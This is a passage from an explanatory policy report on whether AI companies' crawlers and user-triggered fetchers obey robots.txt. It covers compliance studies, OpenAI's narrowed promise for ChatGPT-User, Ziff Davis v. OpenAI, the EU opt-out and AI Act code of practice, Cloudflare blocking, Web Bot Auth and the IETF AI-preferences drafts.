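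In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open the pages. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant each read robots.txt first and then stayed out. The researchers identified 23 fetchers behind apps that outside developers had built for ChatGPT's app store. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. OpenAI had publicly promised that its crawlers would respect robots.txt. Few website owners would recognise the name of a small app developer, so these developers had less reputation to lose.

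This is good evidence of how the large companies' software behaved by default, but weaker evidence that the rule bound those companies, because the test sites contained only basic text and images that nobody needed.

Licensing deals are some evidence that OpenAI obeys robots.txt on more valuable sites. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their bans on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had just signed agreements with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. If OpenAI had been willing to ignore the bans, it would have had less reason to sign. But publishers were also suing AI companies over copyright at the time, so the deals don't prove that OpenAI was obeying robots.txt.

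### Compliance with stricter rules

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied busier, real websites. Over 40 days in early 2025, they recorded the traffic of 130 bots that declared their names across 36 of their university's sites. In their main experiment, staff changed the robots.txt file on one of these sites every two weeks.

The original robots.txt file excluded only a few technical pages. The next version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third allowed them into only one folder, and the last banned them from the whole site. Eight search bots, including Googlebot, kept full access throughout at the university's request.

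Each bot received a score for each rule. For the waiting rule, the score was the share of gaps between the bot's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the folder rule, it was the share of requests that went to the permitted folder or to robots.txt. For the full ban, it was the share of requests that went to robots.txt.

| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
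| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers (mostly training) | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Crawlers for search-ranking tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers run by a program, without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average, including other types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules, and average compliance does fall. But many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between requests before they were asked to, and a bot that made only one request counted as fully compliant. The high score for the waiting rule therefore partly reflects how easy the rule was to meet.

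The results differ when each bot is compared with its own earlier behaviour. Of the 27 bots tested for a change, six raised their score significantly under the waiting rule, the mildest, and 12 did so under the full ban, the strictest. One of those 12 still scored only 1 percent.

GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User all scored 100 percent for compliance under the full ban. PerplexityBot scored 20 percent, Applebot 4 percent and Bytespider 3 percent. Bytespider's result matches Liu and colleagues' findings, but Applebot's contradicts them.

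Applebot probably scored low because of a policy that Apple publishes in its guidance for website owners: Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot. The university's strict files gave Googlebot full access, whereas the files that Liu and colleagues used did not mention Googlebot. Applebot still departed from RFC 9309, which requires a crawler without its own block of rules to follow the rules under the asterisk.

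ChatGPT-User's scores are also odd, since it scored 13 percent under the folder rule and then obeyed the full ban perfectly. One possible cause is that it was still working from an old copy of the file when the folder rule took effect. Fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week. The search engine row is hard to interpret because the researchers do not say whether it includes the bots that had permission to go anywhere.

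Impostors can also use a well-known crawler's name, but this seems to explain little of the disobedience. Only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 recorded visits came from suspicious networks, though the university's filters may have removed other impostors first. A bigger limitation is that the researchers could score only bots that declared a name, and operators who plan to ignore the rules have good reason not to declare one.

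### OpenAI narrows its promise

On 9 December 2025 OpenAI rewrote the web page that describes its crawlers. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the old text had applied robots.txt to all three of OpenAI's main bots, while the new text mentioned only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. For the third, ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now says that because a user initiates the visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". This wording leaves OpenAI free to obey the file or not, though PPC Land took it to mean that ChatGPT-User would ignore it.

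OpenAI risked little by breaking its promise to website owners, because they had no contract with it over ChatGPT-User. It also had more to gain from breaking the promise than before. It had opened ChatGPT's search features to all free users a year earlier, and each page the assistant could not open might lead to a worse answer. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, but the compliance condition predicts that a company will drop a voluntary rule when G grows and nothing else changes.

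OpenAI still promises that GPTBot, its crawler for training data, will obey robots.txt. It probably loses little by keeping that promise, since a model trained on billions of pages barely depends on any one of them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models have another reason to obey robots.txt when they collect training data.

### Which fetchers read the file in 2026

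In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested user-triggered fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites the researchers ran. Each question included a web address with a unique tag, so the researchers could tell which service had requested a page even if the request hid its origin.

Anthropic's Claude-User made 99.9 percent of its page requests within an hour after requesting robots.txt. It kept each copy for about an hour, so a new ban could take that long to reach it. ChatGPT-User never requested the file.

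The researchers also found no request for robots.txt that they could trace to xAI. They might have missed one, because xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser and a request for robots.txt could not carry the identifying tag. Because the fetcher looks like an ordinary browser, an owner who wants to ban it also does not know what name to write in the file. Blocking its addresses would also be hard, because it sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks.

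Chen and colleagues' test websites allowed every crawler to fetch every page, so the test could show whether fetchers read robots.txt but not whether they would obey a ban. Anthropic promises that Claude-User obeys the file, but the test shows only that it reads it. ChatGPT-User did not read the file, which is more informative because a fetcher can hardly follow rules it has not seen. OpenAI could still, in principle, rely on a copy collected by another of its crawlers.

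The three studies together suggest that ChatGPT-User's behavior changed. In late 2024 it stayed out of a site that banned it, and in early 2025 it scored 100 percent for compliance with a full ban, but in autumn 2026 it did not check robots.txt. The studies used different methods, and none tested it just before and just after December 2025, so they don't show exactly when its behavior changed.

### Is an AI assistant a kind of browser?

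OpenAI bases its position on a comparison between ChatGPT-User and an ordinary web browser. Chrome and Firefox do not check robots.txt when a person opens a page, and nobody expects them to. In its view, ChatGPT-User does the same job because it fetches a page that one person wants. People already use software that alters pages on their behalf, such as ad blockers and screen readers.

RFC 9309 gives the argument some support. It defines crawlers as automated clients and gives the example of a search engine that follows links across the web. As Chen and colleagues note, the RFC does not mention fetches that a user triggers. But ChatGPT-User is also an automated client in the ordinary sense, so the definition does not clearly exclude it.

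Publishers reply that the person never visits the page, because the assistant reads it and writes an answer. The publisher pays to deliver the page but cannot show the reader an advertisement or offer a subscription. Few readers then visit the source. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1 percent of the time. According to PPC Land, some publishers see OpenAI's exemption as a way to get around an established standard by renaming the same activity.

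The best evidence against the comparison with a browser is that some AI services reuse a fetched page for other customers. A browser may store a page, but only for the person using it. Chen and colleagues had one account ask about a page and then another ask about a different part of it. With OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the second account got a correct answer although the website had received no new request. OpenAI kept copies for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI sometimes gave outdated answers for a day or more after a page had changed.

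A stored page that serves many customers looks more like part of a search index than a browser's copy. Reusing the page spares the website some traffic, and a company could avoid this objection by fetching the page again for each person. But as the services work now, the browser comparison fits the request much better than it fits the later use of the page.

Anthropic sells the same kind of assistant and has reached a different conclusion from its competitors.

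| Company | Stated policy on user-triggered fetches | Chen and colleagues' main test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | robots.txt "may not apply" | Never requested the file |
| Anthropic | Obeys robots.txt | Requested it before 99.9% of page requests |
| xAI | None stated | No request that the researchers could trace |
| Google | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not included |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores robots.txt | Not included |

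PPC Land dates Google's policy to March 2026, when Google added an agent that browses for users to its list of user-triggered fetchers. Google and Perplexity give the same reason as OpenAI, that a person asked for the page.

If a site bans both Claude-User and ChatGPT-User, Claude cannot open its pages for a user who asks, while ChatGPT probably can. If Anthropic keeps its promise, it gives up access that it wants and that its competitors take, so it is the clearest example in this evidence of a company that robots.txt binds. The more sites ban Claude-User, the more Anthropic gives up. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites figures from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, showing that 26 percent of North American sites and 9 percent of European sites banned Claude-User in the first half of 2026.

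### What TollBit's data add

TollBit also helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it benefits when publishers think robots.txt does not work. Its figures are still useful because they come from live websites with pages that AI companies want.

TollBit (2025) reported that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30 percent, but another press account gives 13 percent, so the 30 percent figure is uncertain. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that ChatGPT-User had the highest rate that quarter, 42 percent.

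Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached banned addresses. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and the bot from the search company You.com each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name.

These numbers do not form a reliable trend. The earlier figures are shares of all AI bot requests, while the 2026 figure covers page fetchers in Europe. Violations can also rise because site owners add bans, even if crawlers behave as before. Newer fetchers can look compliant because site owners have not yet banned them.

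TollBit counts every request for a banned page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Bytespider's poor record agrees with both earlier studies. But many of the visits counted for ChatGPT-User are of the kind that OpenAI has exempted, so whether they are violations depends on the browser argument. The data still help to close the gap in Chen and colleagues' test, because they indicate that ChatGPT-User fetches pages whose owners have banned it. Some of those visits may come from impostors, but impostors would have to be very common to account for nearly half of the sites.

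### Side effects for archives and researchers

Bans also affect people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Common Crawl publishes free copies of billions of web pages, which both academic researchers and AI companies use, so site owners who want to keep their text out of AI models often ban its crawler, CCBot. Among the popular sites that Liu and colleagues tracked up to October 2024, owners restricted CCBot and GPTBot most often.

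Because CCBot obeys robots.txt, a site that bans it keeps its pages out of future editions of Common Crawl's archive for everyone, including linguists and historians. Liu and colleagues used the archive to reconstruct how robots.txt files had changed over time.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues documented the early growth of these bans in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of about 14,000 websites that supply popular training datasets. Restrictions rose quickly between 2023 and 2024, and site owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers. According to Kim and colleagues, Longpre's team argued that tight controls may reduce the quality of open datasets.

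Large companies can get around this problem in ways that a university or non-profit often cannot. They can buy licences, as OpenAI did, or keep using text they collected before the bans. A company that ignores robots.txt does not face the problem. Bans therefore most affect those who obey them and cannot afford licences, much as restrictive model licences mainly affect careful users.

Web archives have lost material too. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would stop the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages, from saving most Reddit pages. Reddit said that AI companies had been copying its content from the archive.

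Bans may also change the mix of available text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that only 9.1 percent of misinformation sites with a robots.txt file banned an AI crawler, compared with 60 percent of reputable news sites. If crawlers obey, unreliable sites will make up a larger share of the news available for training models. Nobody has shown that this has made models less accurate, and companies that can afford licensing deals regain access to some reputable news.

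News publishers that banned AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to a study by researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, as reported by PPC Land. Data on human browsing also showed a fall, so the loss did not come only from the missing bots.

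## When do courts, regulators and network operators make a voluntary rule binding?

A publisher that catches an AI crawler ignoring its robots.txt file can sue the operator, complain to a regulator, or have a network company block the crawler. Whether a lawsuit or complaint works depends heavily on whether the dispute takes place in the United States or Europe.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, Mashable and other websites, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that GPTBot had copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. It also alleges that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on robots.txt, then reconfigured GPTBot to ignore the files after OpenAI employees found that complying with them interfered with their work. The studies that found that GPTBot complied with robots.txt used other sites, so they neither confirm nor refute these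 allegations.

One of Ziff Davis's claims relied on Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 to stop people from breaking digital locks. A plaintiff has to show that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to the work and that the defendant circumvented it. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work, such as a password on a subscription site.

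Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court for the Southern District of New York, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes him comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler that ignores the request can reach the page without a key.

Ziff Davis had asked to add allegations about industry practice, including that reputable operators program their bots to obey robots.txt by default. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused on 18 December. He reasoned that robots.txt stops a bot only if the bot's maker has chosen to make it obey the file. Since the circumvention claim failed at the first test, he did not need to decide whether OpenAI had circumvented anything. RFC 9309's disclaimer about access authorization supports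 his reading.

A victory would have given robots.txt a lot of legal force. Statutory damages under Section 1201 start at $200 per act of circumvention, so a crawler that fetched a million banned pages could have cost its operator $200 million, if a court counted every page separately. Non-commercial crawlers would have faced the same risk. The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it had stopped following robots.txt on US government and military sites, and hoped to stop following it more widely, because rules meant for search engines did not suit archives well.

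The ruling leaves several other claims open:

- **Copyright infringement.** Whether copying articles for training is lawful depends mainly on fair use. Stein's ruling on Section 1201 does not decide this.
- **Trespass to chattels.** This old claim covers interference with someone's property, including servers. In 2000 a California court used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction search site, from crawling eBay about 100,000 times a day. Plaintiffs usually have to show harm to their machines, which is hard if a crawler is polite.
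- **Computer fraud.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorization. The Supreme Court suggested in 2021 that the question is whether a "gate" is up or down. A federal appeals court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that pages open to everyone probably have no gate to get past.
- **Contract.** Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of use, but a crawler's operator may never have agreed to them.

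According to a post on Goldman's blog, Stein's decision depended on the wording of Section 1201, so it does not control the other claims. The post adds that scrapers will probably still cite the lawn comparison when a plaintiff argues that robots.txt is a gate. A database search for the post found only 17 cases that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion, which helps explain why the law is still unsettled after three decades.

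Site owners who want to rely on Section 1201 probably need a technical barrier to access. In 2007 a California court found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, probably qualified. Ticketmaster had sued a company whose software got past it.

### The European right to opt out

In the European Union, a copyright owner's refusal can make copying illegal. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information). This permission does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online material. A company then needs a licence to mine the work. A separate exception for scientific research has no such opt-out.

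Deciding what counts as machine-readable is the hard part. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles lists of images for AI training, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke in 2021 to check it against its description. The picture agency's terms banned automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary prose. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION in December 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court required a reservation of rights that software can act on automatically, not just read.

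That test favours robots.txt over terms of use, but the result could change with the date of the copying, because the court asked what software could do when LAION made its copy. Language models can now interpret a page of legal terms, so a judge might decide differently about a copy made in 2026.

Robots.txt is also limited as a legal notice because it covers only where named crawlers may go and not how anyone may use the pages. A site owner who bans GPTBot has clearly refused OpenAI's training crawler, but has not clearly reserved rights against a company the owner has never heard of. Wolters Kluwer's commentator, who helps edit a draft vocabulary for AI preferences at the IETF, argues that automatic compliance is impossible until the opt-out formats share defined terms.

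The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first case on generative AI, C-250/25, began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. In the example in the case, a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

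On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court's judges, called the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He still gave a provisional answer, that the mining exception generally permits training. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that this holds unless publishers opt out.

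Szpunar was stricter about chatbot answers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, an answer may infringe a press publisher's rights if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. It may also infringe them if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly agreed to this use, but doubted that the dolphin summary infringed anything.

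The first of those two routes resembles the American test, since both depend on whether somebody got past a barrier. The press release gives a paywall as its example of a barrier, and a file that only contains a request is much less likely to count as one. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations.

The opinion has also drawn criticism from the other direction. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in it, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. If Schrepel is right, a legal power to refuse would do little for a publisher that gets most of its readers from the company it would be refusing.

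### How RFC 9309 became a regulatory commitment

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, builds on the 2019 opt-out. Article 53(1)(c) requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the company identifies and respects reservations under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The Act does not name a file format for these reservations.

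The code of practice for general-purpose AI supplied one. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, commits signatories to use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it. The commitment extends to later versions if the IETF demonstrates that AI companies and content owners can implement them. (Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced support for a new training opt-out, as Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, describes, but it is still only a proposal.)

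A company joins the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by sending the European Commission a signed form. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission accepts the code as adequate evidence that a company is meeting its duties under the EU AI Act, so signatories face less paperwork and legal uncertainty than companies that prove compliance in their own way. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises signatories. They also promise to publish details of their crawlers and to accept complaints from rightsholders, which should make breaches easier to spot.

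The IETF's request became a promise to a regulator, but the IETF gained no power. The chapter states that following the code is not the same as complying with copyright law, so a company could obey every robots.txt file it meets and still lose in court.

### What the code leaves out

By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show that it meets its copyright duties by other means. Meta, Apple, ByteDance and Perplexity are not on the list. The European Commission confirms in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* that the AI Office supervises every provider, whether or not it signed. But a company that did not sign has not promised to follow RFC 9309.

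As with treaties, the companies that signed the code seem to be ones already inclined to follow it. In early 2025, months before the code existed, crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already obeyed Kim and colleagues' full ban, while those from Perplexity, Apple and ByteDance mostly did not. If someone finds next year that signatories respect robots.txt more than other companies, that alone will not show that the code changed anything. The code could still matter later by making it harder for a signatory to stop complying.

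Measure 1.3 also applies only when a company crawls the web, or has someone else do so, for text and data mining and to train its models, so it excludes user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI's narrower promise of December 2025 has nearly the same scope, since it still covers GPTBot but no longer covers ChatGPT-User.

A signatory also does not break Measure 1.3 by training on a dataset that a third party collected while ignoring robots.txt, although copyright law still applies. One of publishers' main fears about Google is that opting out of training will hurt their place in search results, but companies that run search engines are only "encouraged" to make sure it does not.

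The legal position of a bot that ignores robots.txt therefore depends on the bot's purpose as well as the country.

| Legal route | Training crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 1201 | No breach, according to Stein | Probably no breach, for the same reason |
| EU Article 4 opt-out | Needs a licence if the opt-out is valid | Unsettled |
| EU code, Measure 1.3 | Breaks a signatory's commitment | Not covered |
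| EU press publishers' right | Not covered, in Szpunar's view | Depends on how the bot got in and how closely the answer follows the article |

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. A 1 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of €3 million, about a hundred times the figure worked out earlier for the Californian privacy settlement.

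The chance may be much lower than that at present. There seems to be no public record of the AI Office acting against any company over robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that the procedural rules for fines were still a draft. Under that draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and some investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the final rules keep this, a company that ignores opt-outs today could still be fined in the 2030s, which gives it some reason to comply before enforcement starts.

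The list of other opt-out formats is also late. Besides robots.txt, Measure 1.3 requires signatories to respect formats that standards bodies have adopted, or that are widely used and that rightsholders, AI companies and others have "generally agreed" in EU-level talks. The Commission opened a consultation on these formats and, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, committed to publishing a list and reviewing it at least every two years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* records that the consultation closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned.

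CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, from an association of picture agencies, describes strong disagreement in the talks over the seven formats under review. The Commission held a first workshop on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). It then postponed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a technology industry association's blog. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) complained that there was still no agreed standard and that companies did not respect existing tools. The Commission does not appear to have published the list.

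Both sides have a reasonable complaint. The technology association objects that the Commission excluded its industry's trade groups from the workshops, and that labels inside image files are unreliable because websites routinely remove them. But a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files, so a label inside the image file may be the only way to opt out. The Commission has been studying a third approach, a central register that would recognise a work by its digital fingerprint wherever it appeared.

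Data protection law may also push AI developers to follow robots.txt. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on scraping personal data to train generative AI. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) lists measures that companies could take to avoid collecting more personal data than they need, including leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that signs of opposition include robots.txt and CAPTCHAs. The draft, which was open for comment until 30 October, is advice on how to meet a legal duty. If the final guidelines keep this measure, a company that ignored robots.txt could have to justify that to a privacy regulator, even if it had never signed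 the code.

### Blocking crawlers at the network

Cloudflare, an American company, sits between roughly a fifth of the world's websites and their visitors. Each request for a page reaches Cloudflare's computers first, and they can refuse it. Cloudflare recognises bots by their declared names, IP addresses and behaviour.

This makes Cloudflare the kind of gatekeeper that decided the outcome in the invented example at the start. In 2025 it added a tool that connects its blocking to robots.txt. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) explains that site owners can see which crawlers requested forbidden pages, who operates them, which rule they broke and how often. Owners can then block those crawlers. A crawler that uses its own name is therefore almost certain to be caught, but the usual penalty is losing access to one owner's sites, not to every site that Cloudflare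 serves.

Defaults extend this to site owners who never look at the tool. In July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owners of newly added domains whether to allow AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, describes a further change set for 15 September 2026, when Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and agents on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. The agent category includes visits triggered by a person's request, which neither Measure 1.3 nor OpenAI's current promise covers. Existing sites would keep their settings, so the change will take a long time to reach most of the web. Owners can also switch the block off.

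There is little independent evidence on how well such blocking works. Liu and colleagues also tested blocking by companies that handle traffic before it reaches a website. They concluded that it protects sites better than robots.txt but has its own limits and was not yet widely used.

The most obvious limit of name-based blocking is that crawlers can disguise themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of responding to blocks on its named crawlers by switching to an undeclared one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed addresses. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day and 20 to 25 million under its own names. If those figures are right, between about a tenth and a quarter of the requests were disguised, so name-based blocking would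 still have stopped most of them. xAI's fetcher is harder to block because it declares no name and constantly changes addresses.

Blocking crawlers can also help in court. Signatories to the EU code promise in Measure 1.2 not to circumvent effective technological measures, and Szpunar's opinion treats circumventing them as a reason to find infringement. In the United States, a company that disguises its crawler to get past a block looks much more like it is circumventing an access control than OpenAI did before Judge Stein. Judges would still have to decide whether a filter that admits every human visitor "effectively controls access" to a page.

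### Web Bot Auth

Bots can disguise themselves partly because websites have had no reliable way to check who is visiting. Any program can call itself GPTBot, and a site can at best compare the program's IP address with a list that OpenAI publishes. Web Bot Auth lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote early drafts, and the IETF set up a working group on the subject in 2025.

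The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website. When its bot requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the site's name and the signature's expiry time. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copied one works only for the same site and a short period.

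A signature proves who sent a request, but not whether the sender will behave well. It does let site owners hold a bot's past behaviour against it, just as ranchers in Shasta County could punish a bad neighbour because they knew whose cattle were in the field.

Signing requests under Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and a bot that wants to avoid being identified has no reason to sign until enough sites treat unsigned bots worse, for instance by blocking them or making them solve puzzles. Honest operators have a reason to sign early, because signing lets them past filters that might otherwise block them as attacks. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses websites for its users, was signing its requests by the summer of 2025. Web Bot Auth is thus a coordination rule that could help enforce restraint rules, somewhat as email signatures became much more useful once Google began rejecting unauthenticated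 mail.

### Who decides who may read the web

The main objection to enforcement by network operators is that it lets a few companies decide which programs may read the web. Suppose a historian writes a small crawler to collect local newspapers' reports of a flood. If the sites rely only on robots.txt, she can read each site's rules and follow them. If most of them use Cloudflare with the default settings, however, Cloudflare may mistake her crawler for an AI company's and block it, and the site owners may not know. A large AI company can negotiate or pay for access.

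Cloudflare also has a financial interest. In 2025 it announced a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page, and it publishes its own vocabulary for stating AI preferences in robots.txt. Wolters Kluwer's commentator warns that without open standards, opt-outs could lead to a new layer of intermediaries that makes paying to crawl the open web normal. Creative Commons supports better identification of bots, but wants safeguards for privacy and public-interest uses.

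Cloudflare's defenders answer that site owners can always change the setting and had very little say before. A default gives some protection to an artist who has never heard of robots.txt. Site owners can also switch to rivals such as Akamai and Fastly, which limits how far Cloudflare can go against its customers' wishes.

That competition does not help the historian, because she is not the customer. When OpenSea tried to enforce royalties, traders moved to a marketplace that didn't. A crawler can reach a newspaper's pages only by getting past whichever company the newspaper has chosen to do its blocking. Blocking therefore has a better chance of binding AI developers than OpenSea's filter had of binding traders. For the same reason, people who are blocked by mistake have little recourse.

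## Who is writing the successor to robots.txt, and will AI companies follow it?

Network blocking and robots.txt control who may fetch a page, but not what a company does with its copy afterwards. A site owner who admits Googlebot to appear in search results has to rely on Google's own setting, Google-Extended, to keep the same pages out of Google's AI models. Since January 2025, the IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has been trying to write a standard that would let owners state such wishes to every company at once.

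### The group and its two drafts

AIPREF followed a workshop in September 2024. The workshop's report, which the RFC Editor published in April 2026, records disagreement about what AI opt-outs would lead to.

The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page requires the group to deliver a vocabulary for stating preferences about AI, a way to attach those preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. It excludes enforcement, checks on a crawler's identity and audits of AI training, so a finished standard would only give content owners a way to state their preferences to companies.

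Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the vocabulary. Thomson edits the attachment draft with Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the robots.txt standard. According to Cooper, people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in the group, while OpenAI has contributed little. Microsoft also submitted proposals. *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension* (Canel and Madhavan, 2025) suggested adding AI rules to robots.txt, and *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content* (Madhavan, Canel and colleagues, 2026) offered a rival vocabulary.

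*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how a site can state a preference in a robots.txt line beginning "Content-Usage" or in a header of the same name that the server sends with each page. The vocabulary defines the short codes used in both places, such as "train-ai=n".

### Search, AI answers and training

Suppose a recipe site earns its money from advertising. Its owner wants search engines to list each recipe with a link and a line or two of text. She doesn't want a chatbot, or an AI summary above the search results, to give the full ingredients and method, because readers would then have little reason to visit her site. She also doesn't want anyone to train a model on her recipes.

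*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, draft of 19 August 2026) defines two categories of use. AI model training means using something to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means use in an application whose main purpose is to pick out pages and send people to them. Each result must link to the page, and any excerpt must help the reader judge whether the page is relevant. Summaries don't count as search.

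The owner can therefore write "train-ai=n, search=y", which covers two of her wishes. An AI answer based on her recipe falls into neither category, so her preference about it is "unknown". The draft takes no position on how to treat an unknown preference. A company that used the recipe in an answer would not contradict any preference she had stated.

Earlier versions of the IETF group's vocabulary came closer to covering her remaining wish. The mid-2025 version had five categories, including one for AI inference, which means running a finished model to produce an answer. A later idea, "ai-output", looked promising at a meeting in Zurich but drew criticism afterwards, according to the minutes of a March 2026 session (IETF, 2026).

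The group argued over AI answers again during three days of meetings in April, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026). Some participants argued that publishers badly needed a category for AI answers, because crawling for them was replacing visits from search. They also complained that chatbots produced "Frankenstein recipes" that could damage a small site's reputation. Another participant objected that trying to control what people do with published information went against the basic bargain of the open web.

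Some cases are also hard to fit into any such category, as when a person pastes a web address into a chatbot and asks about that one page, or when a disabled reader depends on software that reworks pages.

Search was hard to define because, as one of the chairs said in March, nearly all search engines now use AI internally. A search engine may use trained models to rank recipes, for example. If "no training" covered those models, an owner who refused training might disappear from the results, and some participants thought this gave search companies too much power. The August draft therefore lets a search engine train models on a page if it uses them only for search.

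The group went back and forth on training as well. The September 2025 version of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* defined AI broadly enough that a spam filter might count. In April some participants wanted to cover only generative models, so that refusing training would not affect harmless classifiers. Others feared a company could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. A poll of the room strongly favoured the broad definition, but by August the draft covered only generative models again. Its wording partly meets the objection because it depends on what a company uses the model for, not what the company designed it to do.

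### Two missed deadlines

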